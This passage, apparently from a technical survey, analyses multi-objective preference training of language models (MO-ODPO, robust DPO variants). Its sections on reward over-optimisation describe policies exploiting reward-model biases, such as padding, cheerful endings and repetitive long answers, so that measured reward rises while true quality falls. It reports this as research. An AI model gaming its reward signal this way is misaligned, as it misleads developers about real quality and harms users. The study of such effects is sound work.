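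Many of these flips do little direct harm. Choosing B at (0.7, 0.3) lowers the weighted reward by only 0.03. However, that label counts as much as any other, so flips also make the model respond less sharply to the weights. A is preferred in 93% of labels at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, 65% at 0.7 and 20% at 0.6, whereas without flips the labels would switch abruptly from A to B between 0.7 and 0.6.

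Unlike most human-labelled datasets, MO-ODPO has the scores behind every label. A developer who knew the typical size of the errors in these scores could replace each label with the probability that it is correct, and use that as $q$ in DPO-PRO. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* lists the method of Gupta and colleagues among those whose reward scores could supply $q$, but suggests converting the scores with the Bradley-Terry model. That would not work well with rewards between 0 and 1, because margins of 0.03 and 0.30 would become probabilities of 51% and 57%, and with $\rho=0.1$ the model would learn nothing from either. With the hard labels that MO-ODPO uses, $q$ is always 0 or 1, and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO.

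A different risk with Dr. DPO is that it may reduce the influence of the pairs that would train the model to respond to the weights in its prompt. Early in training, the model does not yet respond to these weights, and it comes to prefer B on this pair because B is the correct choice at most weightings. When the prompt then gives weights that favour A, the model contradicts the label, so Dr. DPO reduces the pair's influence. The selection rule of Vu and colleagues instead favours labels that are likely to contradict the model.

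### Whether fresh samples average errors out

Fresh responses can average out errors that vary independently from one pair to the next. If 25 pairs like A and B, at weights of (0.7, 0.3), each had their own scoring errors, each label would have a 35% chance of being wrong, but the chance that most of the 25 were wrong would be only about 6%. DPO's updates to shared parameters add up in much the same way, although it doesn't take a vote.

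A reward model, however, usually gives a response the same score every time, so scoring it again repeats the error. New responses help only if they do not share the feature that the reward model misjudges. Suppose half the variance of each error is common to all pairs of this kind. Then even with unlimited fresh pairs, the majority would favour the wrong response with a probability of 29%, not much better than the 35% for a single label.

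This helps to explain an apparent disagreement. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that more data is unlikely to remove the noise in preferences, while the error bound for rDPO shrinks as the number of pairs grows. The bound assumes that labels flip independently, whereas the argument also covers inconsistent people and faulty reward models. When a language model labels the pairs, asking it about each pair several times can reduce the random part of the error. The health-programme dataset, for example, used ten verdicts per pair to estimate the judge's uncertainty.

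The flip rate may also rise during online training, because the model's two responses to a prompt may become more alike as it improves, shrinking their score differences. If both differences between A and B were halved while the errors stayed the same size, the flip rate would rise from 0.1% to 7% at (1, 0) and from 2% to 14% at equal weights. The increase would be smaller if similar responses also received similar errors, since those errors would cancel in the comparison.

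No published experiment appears to have added label flips to MO-ODPO, or to any other method that trains on fresh responses for several objectives. The DPO flip tests described above all use fixed datasets and train for a single overall preference. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) derives how many noisy comparisons are needed to approximate the Pareto front, but it studies reward inference and does not test online DPO.

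The closest experimental evidence comes from Vu and colleagues, who use a separate estimator of each objective's preferences to choose which labels to request. When they skipped the estimators' initial training, average reward fell in every round on all three datasets. Poor estimates can therefore harm multi-objective online training, but the labels themselves came from the same reward models as before.

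A direct test would add errors of known size to MO-ODPO's reward scores. One run could draw a new error for each response, and another could make the error depend on a fixed feature of the response, with the errors set to flip the same share of preference labels in both runs. Comparing the two runs' Pareto fronts under the original scores would show how much of the error averages out with fresh sampling and how much repeats.

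## Errors in the reward models that do the labelling

Fresh samples can average out a reward model's random errors but not its systematic ones. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 to the score of any response that ends with a cheerful summary, although this ending makes a response 0.02 worse. The model will then mislabel every pair of responses that differ only in that ending.

In online training, each wrong label also makes the cheerful ending more common in later samples. Because the optimal model re-weights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, a net advantage of 0.03 with $\beta=0.01$ multiplies the odds of that ending by $e^3$, or about 20. An ending that appeared in one response in 20 would appear in about half. MO-ODPO's labels ignore the size of the advantage, and training on them has no finite optimum, so it could make the ending even more common.

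### Measuring reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward while the quality it is supposed to measure stops improving or falls. To detect it, researchers need a second measure of quality. In most experiments this is a "gold" reward model, usually a larger one, whose scores they treat as the truth. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) divides the training reward and the true reward by the absolute values of their respective starting points, then subtracts the second result from the first to get the "Goodhart gap". If the training reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the gap is $1.6-1.1=0.5$.

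Over-optimisation also affects offline DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and two related methods, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries. At $\beta=0.01$, most of the methods tested did best after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as the model's KL divergence from the reference model kept rising.

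Labelling errors cannot explain this decline, because the gold model supplied the labels as well as the final scores. Nguyen and colleagues instead blame the way offline DPO limits drift. Near the start of training, the loss on a pair is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,d + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,d^2,$$

where $d$ is the log-ratio margin. The middle term pushes the margin up and the squared term holds it back. On responses from the current model, the squared term's gradient points in the same direction as that of a KL penalty. On old responses this holds only while the model stays close to the reference model. Their remedy, IS-DPO, gives more weight to old pairs that the current model is still likely to produce, and it largely avoided the decline.

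Online DPO therefore removes one cause of over-optimisation, but the labeller's errors remain. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured the effect of these errors on models that write stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it agreed with 79% of held-out vote labels. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts, and each of these labelled fresh stories for online DPO. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others answered immediately.

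The gold judge's ratings usually peaked before training ended. Across eight matched settings, they fell from their peak by an average of 60 Elo points with answer-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, a model at its peak would beat its final version about 59% and 68% of the time, respectively. Picking the highest of about 47 noisy ratings exaggerates these falls, but this hardly explains the run that dropped from 803 to 501. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the largest story-writing model peaked much earlier than the others, at around step 130 of 460.

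A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicted how well it trained a model. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the answer-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better model than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

However, the gold judge may have its own weaknesses. It is an answer-only model from the same family as the smaller judges, so it may share their preferences. In one setting with an answer-only judge, 94% of the best-rated model's stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the best stories from both kinds of training, those from answer-only training won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive.

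### Shared and independent biases across objectives

With several objectives, each reward model has its own error. Let $e_k$ be the error on objective $k$, and split it into a part $c$ that all the reward models share and a part $u_k$ that is specific to one. Because the weights sum to 1, the error in the weighted reward is

$$\sum_k w_k e_k = c + \sum_k w_k u_k.$$

The error that the reward models share is the same whatever the weights. The errors specific to each model can offset one another. If they are independent with equal variance, the variance of their weighted sum is $\sum_k w_k^2$ times the variance of a single model's specific error. With two objectives, this factor is 0.5 at equal weights, 0.82 at (0.9, 0.1) and 1 at (1, 0), so users with extreme preferences benefit least from the offsetting.

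Consider a concise response that truly scores 0.70 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a padded version that truly scores 0.65 on both. The concise response is better at every weighting. Now suppose one or both reward models misjudge the padding by 0.10:

| Error on the padded response | Its measured scores (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Weightings at which it wins, out of eleven |
|---|---|---|
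| None | 0.65, 0.65 | 0 |
| Helpfulness model overrates it | 0.75, 0.65 | 5 |
| Helpfulness model overrates it, harmlessness model underrates it | 0.75, 0.55 | 3 |
| Both models overrate it | 0.75, 0.75 | 11 |

If only the helpfulness model is wrong, the padded response wins when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5. An opposite error in the harmlessness model raises this threshold to 0.75. But if both models score the padded response higher, no choice of weights prevents the wrong label.

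The single-model errors also distort what the weights mean. A model trained on the second row would learn to pad its answers when users ask for more helpfulness. It would still look steerable, because its measured helpfulness would rise as requested.

Shared errors are plausible in MO-ODPO's dialogue benchmark, where both reward models are PaLM 2 XS models trained on Anthropic-HH. The summarisation benchmark is closer to the third row, since one reward model favours comprehensive summaries and the other favours short ones. These opposing preferences give some protection when the weights are balanced, but none when a user puts all the weight on one objective.

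### Score scales and the meaning of a weight

Even two accurate reward models can give the weights an unintended meaning if their scores have different scales. If the first model's scores are spread over a range $s_1$ and the second's over $s_2$, a nominal weight $w$ on the first has the same effect as a weight of

$$w' = \frac{w s_1}{w s_1 + (1-w)s_2}$$

on scores with equal ranges. Suppose helpfulness runs from −2 to 2 and harmlessness from 0 to 1. A nominal weight of 0.5 on helpfulness then acts like 0.8, and a user who wants real balance has to enter 0.2. Where each scale starts makes no difference to the label, because adding a constant raises both responses' totals equally.

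Gupta and colleagues correct this by rescaling scores to roughly 0 to 1, but the correction is only approximate if a reward model has no fixed limits and developers have to estimate its range from a sample. If one outlier doubled the estimated range of helpfulness scores, the rescaled scores would be half as far apart, and a weight of 0.5 on helpfulness would act like 0.33.

Reward models with equal ranges can still have unequal influence on the labels, because a model's influence depends on how much its scores typically differ between two responses to the same prompt. If that difference is 0.30 for helpfulness but only 0.05 for harmlessness, because most prompts are innocent, equal weights give helpfulness about 86% of the influence. Developers could rescale by these differences instead, but that would magnify small and possibly meaningless differences in harmlessness.

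MO-ODPO needs to rescale rewards only to balance the objectives. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave each label unchanged, whereas in reinforcement learning it would make the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. Lee and colleagues use ranks within a batch for MAESTRO's adversary, which avoids the need to know the reward ranges. But Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that ranks alone do not justify adding scores from different judges. They recommend calibrating the scores against a common target on separate data.

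Linear rescaling cannot correct a bias because it preserves the order of the two responses on each objective. In the example above, a padded response that scores higher than the concise one on helpfulness will still score higher after rescaling.

### When length and repetition look like a trade-off

Scoring errors can also make two compatible objectives appear to conflict. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) reports a likely case, found while testing whether developers can predict, before training, which objectives MODPO can improve together.

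They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives from two datasets. People assigned the scores in HelpSteer, and GPT-4 assigned those in UltraFeedback. For each pair, they took two measurements before training with MODPO:

- The **conflict rate** is the share of response pairs on which the two objectives favour different responses.
- The **score correlation** shows whether the reference model's more helpful responses also score higher on the other objective. It uses newly generated responses and ArmoRM, the reward model that later evaluates the trained models.

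A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that one model can improve both objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez then trained MODPO models at five or six weights per setting, using Llama-2-7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback. They trained verbosity in both directions, so the seven pairs gave eight settings. ArmoRM scored responses to 400 prompts.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both clearly improved |
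|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer* | | | |
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity, longer | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| Verbosity, shorter | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| *UltraFeedback* | | | |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measured correlations predicted the results well on HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness at every weight, while a preference for shorter answers produced a clear trade-off. On UltraFeedback, the second objective got worse at every weight, even though the high correlations suggested that both objectives would improve. For truthfulness, the reference model scored 0.602 and the MODPO models scored between 0.419 and 0.507.

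The UltraFeedback models became long-winded after training. The reference model averaged 234 words per response, but one MODPO model averaged 972, and 97% of its responses repeated some sequence of four words. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore generated new responses from the same models with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeated four-token sequences. This roughly halved the average length on both datasets. HelpSteer scores hardly changed, but on UltraFeedback the helpfulness score rose by 0.14 on average and the score for the second objective by 0.13.

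With this control, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following all improved over the reference model at every weight. The control removed most of the apparent conflict on those two pairs without any retraining, but truthfulness still scored below the reference at every weight.

It is less clear why the models became so long-winded. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback track length more closely than the human scores in HelpSteer, which also rates verbosity separately. If so, training on labels that favoured longer answers would have made the models long-winded, and ArmoRM would then have scored their answers lower. But the training runs on the two datasets also used different base models and training lengths, so the comparison does not show that AI labels caused the problem.

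The control also does not show that the new responses are really better. It changes their wording and content as well as their length, and ArmoRM scores both versions. ArmoRM's training data include both datasets, and each MODPO model comes from a single training run. It would take a separate judge to tell whether the original responses were worse or ArmoRM penalises repetition too heavily.

To test conflict between the objectives directly, they trained the second objective's reward model only on conflicting UltraFeedback pairs. Instruction-following and helpfulness then came close to a trade-off, but at a helpfulness weight of 0.1 the average response also shrank from 714 words to 212. The change in scores may therefore be due as much to shorter answers as to conflicting labels.

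The study also tested merging the two nearest models, or using only the nearest one, to serve a weight for which no MODPO model exists. Neither method reliably matched a model trained at that weight. On PKU-SafeRLHF, merging came closer on harmlessness, with an average gap of 1.18 against 2.32 for the nearest model. On helpfulness the gaps were about equal, at 1.11 for merging and 1.06 for the nearest model.

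### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models for the same objective. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes versions that optimise the average score, the lowest score, or a score adjusted for uncertainty. A variant that needs less compute averages the reward models' parameters, so only one model has to score responses during training.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows what averaging can achieve. With $J$ reward models, the variance of the average error is

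$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.10. In the last column below, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.08 and the independent part 0.06, which combine to give 0.10.

| Reward models averaged | Error if fully independent | Error if partly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.084 |
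| 10 | 0.032 | 0.082 |

Ten partly similar reward models are barely better than five, and adding more never brings the error below 0.08. For MO-ODPO with two objectives, using ten models per objective would mean scoring every response 20 times.

Disagreement between the reward models does not reveal the shared error either, because if they all overrate padding by 0.10, they agree perfectly. Afrin and Shihab prove that this case cannot be distinguished from one in which padding really makes responses 0.10 better using the scores alone. Detecting the error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

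Selecting for high scores then favours responses whose scores are inflated by the remaining error. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of $K$ responses, and the average error is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most $s\sqrt{2\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant error on the prompt. For a shared error with $s = 0.08$, this limit is 0.09 with two responses, 0.19 with 16 and 0.30 with 1,000. Each MO-ODPO label compares only two responses, but training accumulates the effects of many such choices.

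The experimental evidence fits this analysis. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble of judges made the reward smoother, but after long training the reward kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell, just as with one judge. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more favourable, finding that averaging reward models from different training runs brings the score closer to the gold reward. Averaging helps when the errors come from the randomness of each run, but not when every run learns the same mistake from the same data.

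### Correcting for length

Length is easy to measure, so developers can target it directly. ODIN, which *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* also describes, trains a reward model with one output for length and another for everything else, and discards the length output when scoring responses. Gupta and colleagues applied their per-token penalty to their fronts after training, so it did not change the labels.

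The measured effect of length correction depends on which model judges it. On Anthropic-HH, Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that penalises length. The length-penalised version had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO under a reward model (83.9% to 81.8%) but a much lower one under GPT-4 (58.0% to 71.1%). GPT-4 may be biased towards long answers, so this does not prove that the correction did harm, but the disagreement is a good reason to judge such methods with more than one scorer.

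Correcting a reward model for length bias can also remove detail that users want. In a multi-objective system, a developer could make length a separate objective, as HelpSteer's verbosity scores allow, and let users set its weight. This wouldn't remove the other reward models' bias toward longer responses, so it works best with a correction.

### Held-out scorers, separate judges and retraining

A held-out scorer is not used in training, so the policy is not directly optimised to exploit its particular errors. It can expose large problems, such as the refusals of innocent questions that Lee and colleagues found when they re-scored MAESTRO and its rivals. But a held-out scorer trained on similar data may share the original reward model's mistakes, and its score will then rise along with the training reward.

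If researchers treat the held-out scorer's score as the truth, its random errors make all the training reward models appear wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are independent. They suggest combining measures of different kinds, such as an exact check of the answer and a language-model judge. Factual consistency in summaries may allow a similar combination, but helpfulness has no exact check.

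A separate language-model judge is less likely to share the reward models' errors, so MO-ODPO's 3–15% higher win rates under Gemini are more persuasive evidence of quality than its Pareto fronts. The judge should come from a different model family and assess the same qualities as the reward models. Raychev and colleagues' check used 80 comparisons, which is too few to detect a modest difference even with such a judge.

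Held-out scoring and separate judging detect errors but don't correct the training labels. Retraining the reward models on new judgements of the model's latest responses is one way to correct those labels. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced over-optimisation but never eliminated it, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. For MO-ODPO, each round would need new judgements for every objective, including judgements of responses from the extreme weightings.

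### What the training rewards can say about a Pareto front

In the example where both reward models give padded responses higher scores, suppose one method always gives the concise response and another always gives the padded one. Their measured scores are (0.70, 0.70) and (0.75, 0.75), so the second method Pareto-dominates the first. The first dominates the second on true quality, but re-plotting the front with the same reward models would never reveal this.

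Such a front does show how well a method optimises the rewards it trains on. If two methods use the same reward models, as MO-ODPO and P-MORL do, the method with the outer front optimises those rewards better. The spread of the points also shows whether changing the weights changes the measured scores. Neither result shows that users would prefer the responses, or that a higher weight on harmlessness makes the responses safer.

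Gupta and colleagues chose $\beta=0.01$ because it gave interesting behaviour "without significant reward hacking", but they report no measurement of over-optimisation. The same value led to over-optimisation in Nguyen and colleagues' offline runs. In Raychev and colleagues' online runs, however, even smaller values gave higher gold ratings, so the value of $\beta$ alone does not show whether Gupta and colleagues' runs were over-optimised.

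A better test would score the front at several points in training, using both the original reward models and a held-out set of reward models. If the front moved outwards under the original models but inwards under the held-out ones, the model would be over-optimising. This might happen first at the extreme weights, where a single reward model decides the label and its errors can't be cancelled by the independent errors of others. A developer could then sample those weights less often, or stop training before the balanced settings had finished improving.

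## When preferences or prompts change after training

Even a perfectly accurate reward model captures only the preferences of the people who labelled its training data, on the prompts they saw. After release, the users, their prompts and their preferences can all change. Most methods that prepare for this train one fixed model to perform well on the worst of many possible future datasets. With a steerable model, users can instead respond to these changes by adjusting the objective weights.

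### What can change

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write the data from one group of users, $g$, as a product of three distributions:

$$P_g(x, y_1, y_2, s) = P_g(x)\; P_g(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P_g(s \mid x, y_1, y_2),$$

where $s$ records which response the labeller prefers. The full dataset mixes the groups in proportions $\alpha_g$.

In a **prompt shift**, $P_g(x)$ changes, as when users of a medical assistant start asking about insurance. In a **group shift**, the proportions change, perhaps because nurses take up a product that was popular with patients. In a **change of judgement**, the last factor changes, so the same people shown the same two responses now choose differently. (The middle factor changes as the language model trains, which is the problem that online sampling addresses.)

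Without group labels, a change in the mix of groups can look exactly like a change of judgement. Suppose 90% of patients and 20% of nurses prefer the simpler of two explanations. If patients fall from 70% to 30% of voters and nurses make up the rest, the simpler explanation's share of the votes falls from 69% to 41%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### What new weights can and cannot fix

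If people differ only in how much they value each scored objective, changing the weights can handle both a group shift and a change of judgement. For example, suppose users' helpfulness weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the available models are A, B and C from the first table of trade-offs. A steerable model that switches from A's responses to C's will score 0.78 after the change. If nobody updates the weights, it will keep giving A's responses and score 0.34. A developer who can offer only one fixed model and wants the best worst case would choose B, which scores 0.68 before the change and 0.62 after it. Steering is therefore better than worst-case training only if somebody knows the new weights and enters them.

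| Change after training | Can new weights fix it? |
|---|---|
| More users who value harmlessness over helpfulness | Yes |
| The same users now care more about factual consistency, which has a reward model | Yes |
| Users want answers suited to their local law, which no reward model scores | No |
| Users revise their view of what counts as harmful | No, the harmlessness model is out of date |
| Users ask about subjects absent from training | No, the reward models and the language model may both fail |

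In the third case, changing the weights can still help if the missing quality is related to the scored ones. For example, if answers that respect local law also tend to score well on harmlessness, a higher harmlessness weight will help a little. The weights can't be negative, so users who come to dislike a quality that training rewarded can set its weight to zero but can't give it a negative weight to discourage it.

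### Worst-case weighting of groups

Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, deals with group shift directly. (It shares the abbreviation GRPO with an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.) As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method computes a separate DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ on each group's data and trains against the worst weighting of these losses:

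$$\min_\theta \max_{\omega} \sum_g \omega_g\, \mathcal{L}_g(\theta).$$

If the adversary can choose any weights $\omega_g$ that sum to 1, it puts everything on the group with the highest loss.

The method needs to know which group each label came from, and it still trains one model for everybody. If one group prefers response A 90% of the time and another prefers it 10% of the time, the model minimises the worst-group loss, at 0.69, by favouring neither response. DPO training starts at this loss, so the model learns nothing from such a pair by minimising the worst-group loss. A steerable model could give each group its own answer if an objective weight captures the difference between them.

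A high loss does not always mean that the model serves a group badly. If a group's labels split 60 to 40 on every pair, no model can get its loss below 0.67, whereas a group that splits 95 to 5 can reach 0.20. Worst-group training may keep concentrating on the more divided group even when only the other can still improve. MAESTRO's adversary has a similar problem when it looks for trade-offs with low returns.

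### WDPO and KLDPO

Xu and colleagues' two methods don't use group labels. Both let the adversary change prompts, responses and labels, but they measure the size of the change differently.

WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary can therefore replace a training example with a slightly different one that is not in the dataset. Suppose it moves each example $z_i$ by a small step, and the root mean square of the steps is at most $\rho$. Each loss rises by roughly its gradient times the step. The most damaging choice is to move every example along its own gradient, and further where the gradient is longer, which gives

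$$\text{worst-case loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i;\theta) + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_{z}\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}.$$

WDPO is ordinary DPO plus a penalty that grows with the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the input. If three examples have gradients of length 1, 1 and 5, the root mean square of those lengths is 3, so a radius of 0.01 adds 0.03 to the loss.

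Because text consists of discrete tokens, the implementation takes the gradient with respect to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. This adversary can slightly change the wording of a prompt or response but cannot flip a label. The implemented penalty covers changes of judgement only indirectly, although the theoretical version of WDPO does cover them.

The implementation also drops the square root from the penalty, because averages over the few examples on each processor were too noisy. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that $\sqrt{u} < u$ when the mean squared gradient length $u$ is above 1, so the new penalty is an upper bound on the original. When $u$ is below 1, however, the new penalty is a lower bound. For example, with gradient lengths of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 and $\rho = 0.01$, the original penalty is 0.003 and the new one is 0.0009.

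KLDPO limits the adversary by KL divergence instead. This adversary cannot invent examples, only re-weight the existing ones, and its best choice is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ and a smaller temperature $\tau$ means a stronger adversary. For three pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, the weights are as follows.

| $\tau$ | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.7 | Weight on 1.5 | Weighted loss | KL divergence from equal weights |
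|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 31% | 33% | 36% | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 16% | 26% | 58% | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002% | 0.03% | 99.97% | 1.50 | 1.10 |

In theory, developers choose the radius (the last column) and solve for $\tau$. KLDPO fixes $\tau$ instead, so the ambiguity set changes size during training. At the start, every pair has a loss of 0.69, so all weights are equal and the radius is zero. The radius grows only as the model learns some pairs faster than others.

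The effect of a given $\tau$ also depends on DPO's $\beta$. The Llama experiments use $\beta = 0.01$, so early in training, two pairs whose log-ratio margins differ by 10 have losses that differ by only about 0.05. The harder pair then gets 1.6 times the weight of the easier one at $\tau = 0.1$, and about 22,000 times the weight at $\tau = 0.005$.

### Total-variation robustness to new prompts

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses prompt shift. An adversary changes the weight of each example $i$ in a batch of $n$ from $\frac{1}{n}$ to $q_i$, subject to a limit $\rho$ on the total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |q_i - \frac{1}{n}|$. The adversary can therefore move up to a share $\rho$ of the total weight, which it takes from the examples with the lowest losses and gives to the one with the highest.

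For the three losses above, a radius of 0.2 gives weights of 13%, 33% and 53%. In a batch of 100 pairs, the same radius raises the hardest pair's share of the weight from 1% to 21% and gives the easiest 20 pairs no weight.

Mandal and colleagues applied this re-weighting to reward models, PPO and DPO. They trained Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and tested it on other datasets. The reward-model scores below are averages over five runs on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. Of the DPO test sets, only Unified-Feedback matches the training data.

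| $\rho$ | Reward model, all tasks | Reward model, reasoning | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH-Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3 | 66.8 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 50.5 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 47.4 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
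| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

A small radius helped reward models on reasoning, but the overall gain of 0.6 points is about the size of the standard errors, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 45.0% to 42.5% at $\rho=0.2$. From $\rho=0.4$ upwards, the reward models got much worse. Mandal and colleagues highlight a gain of 23.4 points on one reasoning subset, from a single run at $\rho=0.4$. That run was unusually lucky, scoring between 71% and 85% on every reasoning subset, while the five-run average at the same radius was 52%.

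DPO tolerated larger radii, and its score on the training distribution rose almost steadily with $\rho$. This is odd, because protection against other distributions normally lowers the score on the original one. The re-weighting may be helping in another way, for example by skipping pairs the model has already learned. With PPO, the results on the two new datasets showed no clear trend. The best radius was 0.1, which raised MT-Bench from 59.9 to 61.6.

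### DRO-REBEL

The other methods mostly start from fixed pairs of responses. Sahu and Wells build on REBEL, the online method described earlier that fits score differences instead of preference labels. If $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of a round, the loss on one pair is

$$\ell = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2,$$

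where $\eta$ sets how far the model should move per round. Suppose $y_1$ scores 0.3 higher than $y_2$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The log-ratio gap should then grow by 0.15. If it has grown by only 0.05 so far, the loss is $(0.1-0.3)^2 = 0.04$.

DRO-REBEL replaces the average of these losses with a worst case over each fresh batch. One version reuses the gradient penalty from WDPO, and another reuses the exponential weights from KLDPO. A third, $\chi^2$-REBEL, weights each pair in proportion to how far its loss exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to pairs below it. A pair 3 units above the threshold gets three times the weight of a pair 1 unit above, compared with 7.4 times under exponential weights at $\tau=1$, so the $\chi^2$ version is less sensitive to outliers.

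To find the threshold, Sahu and Wells minimise over $u$

$$u + \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(\ell_i - u,\, 0)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the radius. There seems to be a mistake in this formula. At $\varepsilon=0$ the worst case should equal the average loss, but here the expression falls without limit as $u$ decreases, and the same happens for any radius below 0.5. With their definition of the divergence, the factor $2\varepsilon$ should be $1+\varepsilon$. Their code searches only among the observed losses and some boundary points, so it still produces weights that favour hard pairs, but a small stated radius does not measure the size of the ambiguity set.

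REBEL would combine easily with objective weights in the prompt, since $r$ could be the weighted reward $r_w$. The adversary would then favour both difficult prompts and weightings that the model handles badly. Sahu and Wells tested only fixed mixtures of objectives.

### Tests in which the objectives change

Both groups first ran a small test on emotions, in which they trained GPT-2 on labels from a reward of $\alpha\, r_{\text{anger}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}}$ with $\alpha = 0.1$ and then scored its text at values of $\alpha$ up to 1. In Xu and colleagues' plots, DPO's reward falls as the weight moves towards anger, while the rewards of WDPO and KLDPO stay fairly level. In Sahu and Wells's plots, the robust REBEL variants do better than WDPO and KLDPO, and $\chi^2$-REBEL is the most stable.

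This shift is only a change of objective weights, and reward scores for both objectives were available during training. A steerable model could have followed the change if someone had told it the new $\alpha$, but neither group included one as a baseline. The flat curves are also less informative than they look. For any fixed model, the average reward is $\alpha$ times its average anger score plus $1-\alpha$ times its average fear score, so the whole curve is a straight line between two numbers. A level line means that the two scores are equal, which could be true of an untrained model. (Both groups also tested a geometric mixture, to which this does not apply.)

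The larger tests used ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 objectives that Tsoi and Dönmez also used. Xu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to generate two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, then labelled them with an equal mixture of two objectives. They did this for three pairs of objectives and trained each model for four epochs. They scored the models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures in every setting, but the results appear only as radar charts, so the margins are unclear.

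The paper describes three of the five test objectives as unseen in training. This is exactly right for only one of the three settings:

| Objectives used for training labels | Test objectives not used in training |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness and complexity | All five |
| UltraFeedback helpfulness and HelpSteer coherence | Four |
| HelpSteer correctness and HelpSteer helpfulness | Three (coherence, honesty, overall) |

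The "unseen" objectives are still related to those used in training. In Tsoi and Dönmez's measurements, ArmoRM's helpfulness scores were strongly positively correlated with its scores for correctness, coherence and honesty, so a model that improves on helpfulness will usually improve on the other three too. The overall score is also built from the separate objectives. A harder test would train on helpfulness and measure something that conflicts with it, such as brevity.

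Xu and colleagues also trained on equal mixtures of two objectives and evaluated at seven weightings between them. WDPO with radii of 0.005 and 0.01 was particularly robust on the mixture of helpfulness and coherence. They again report the results only in plots.

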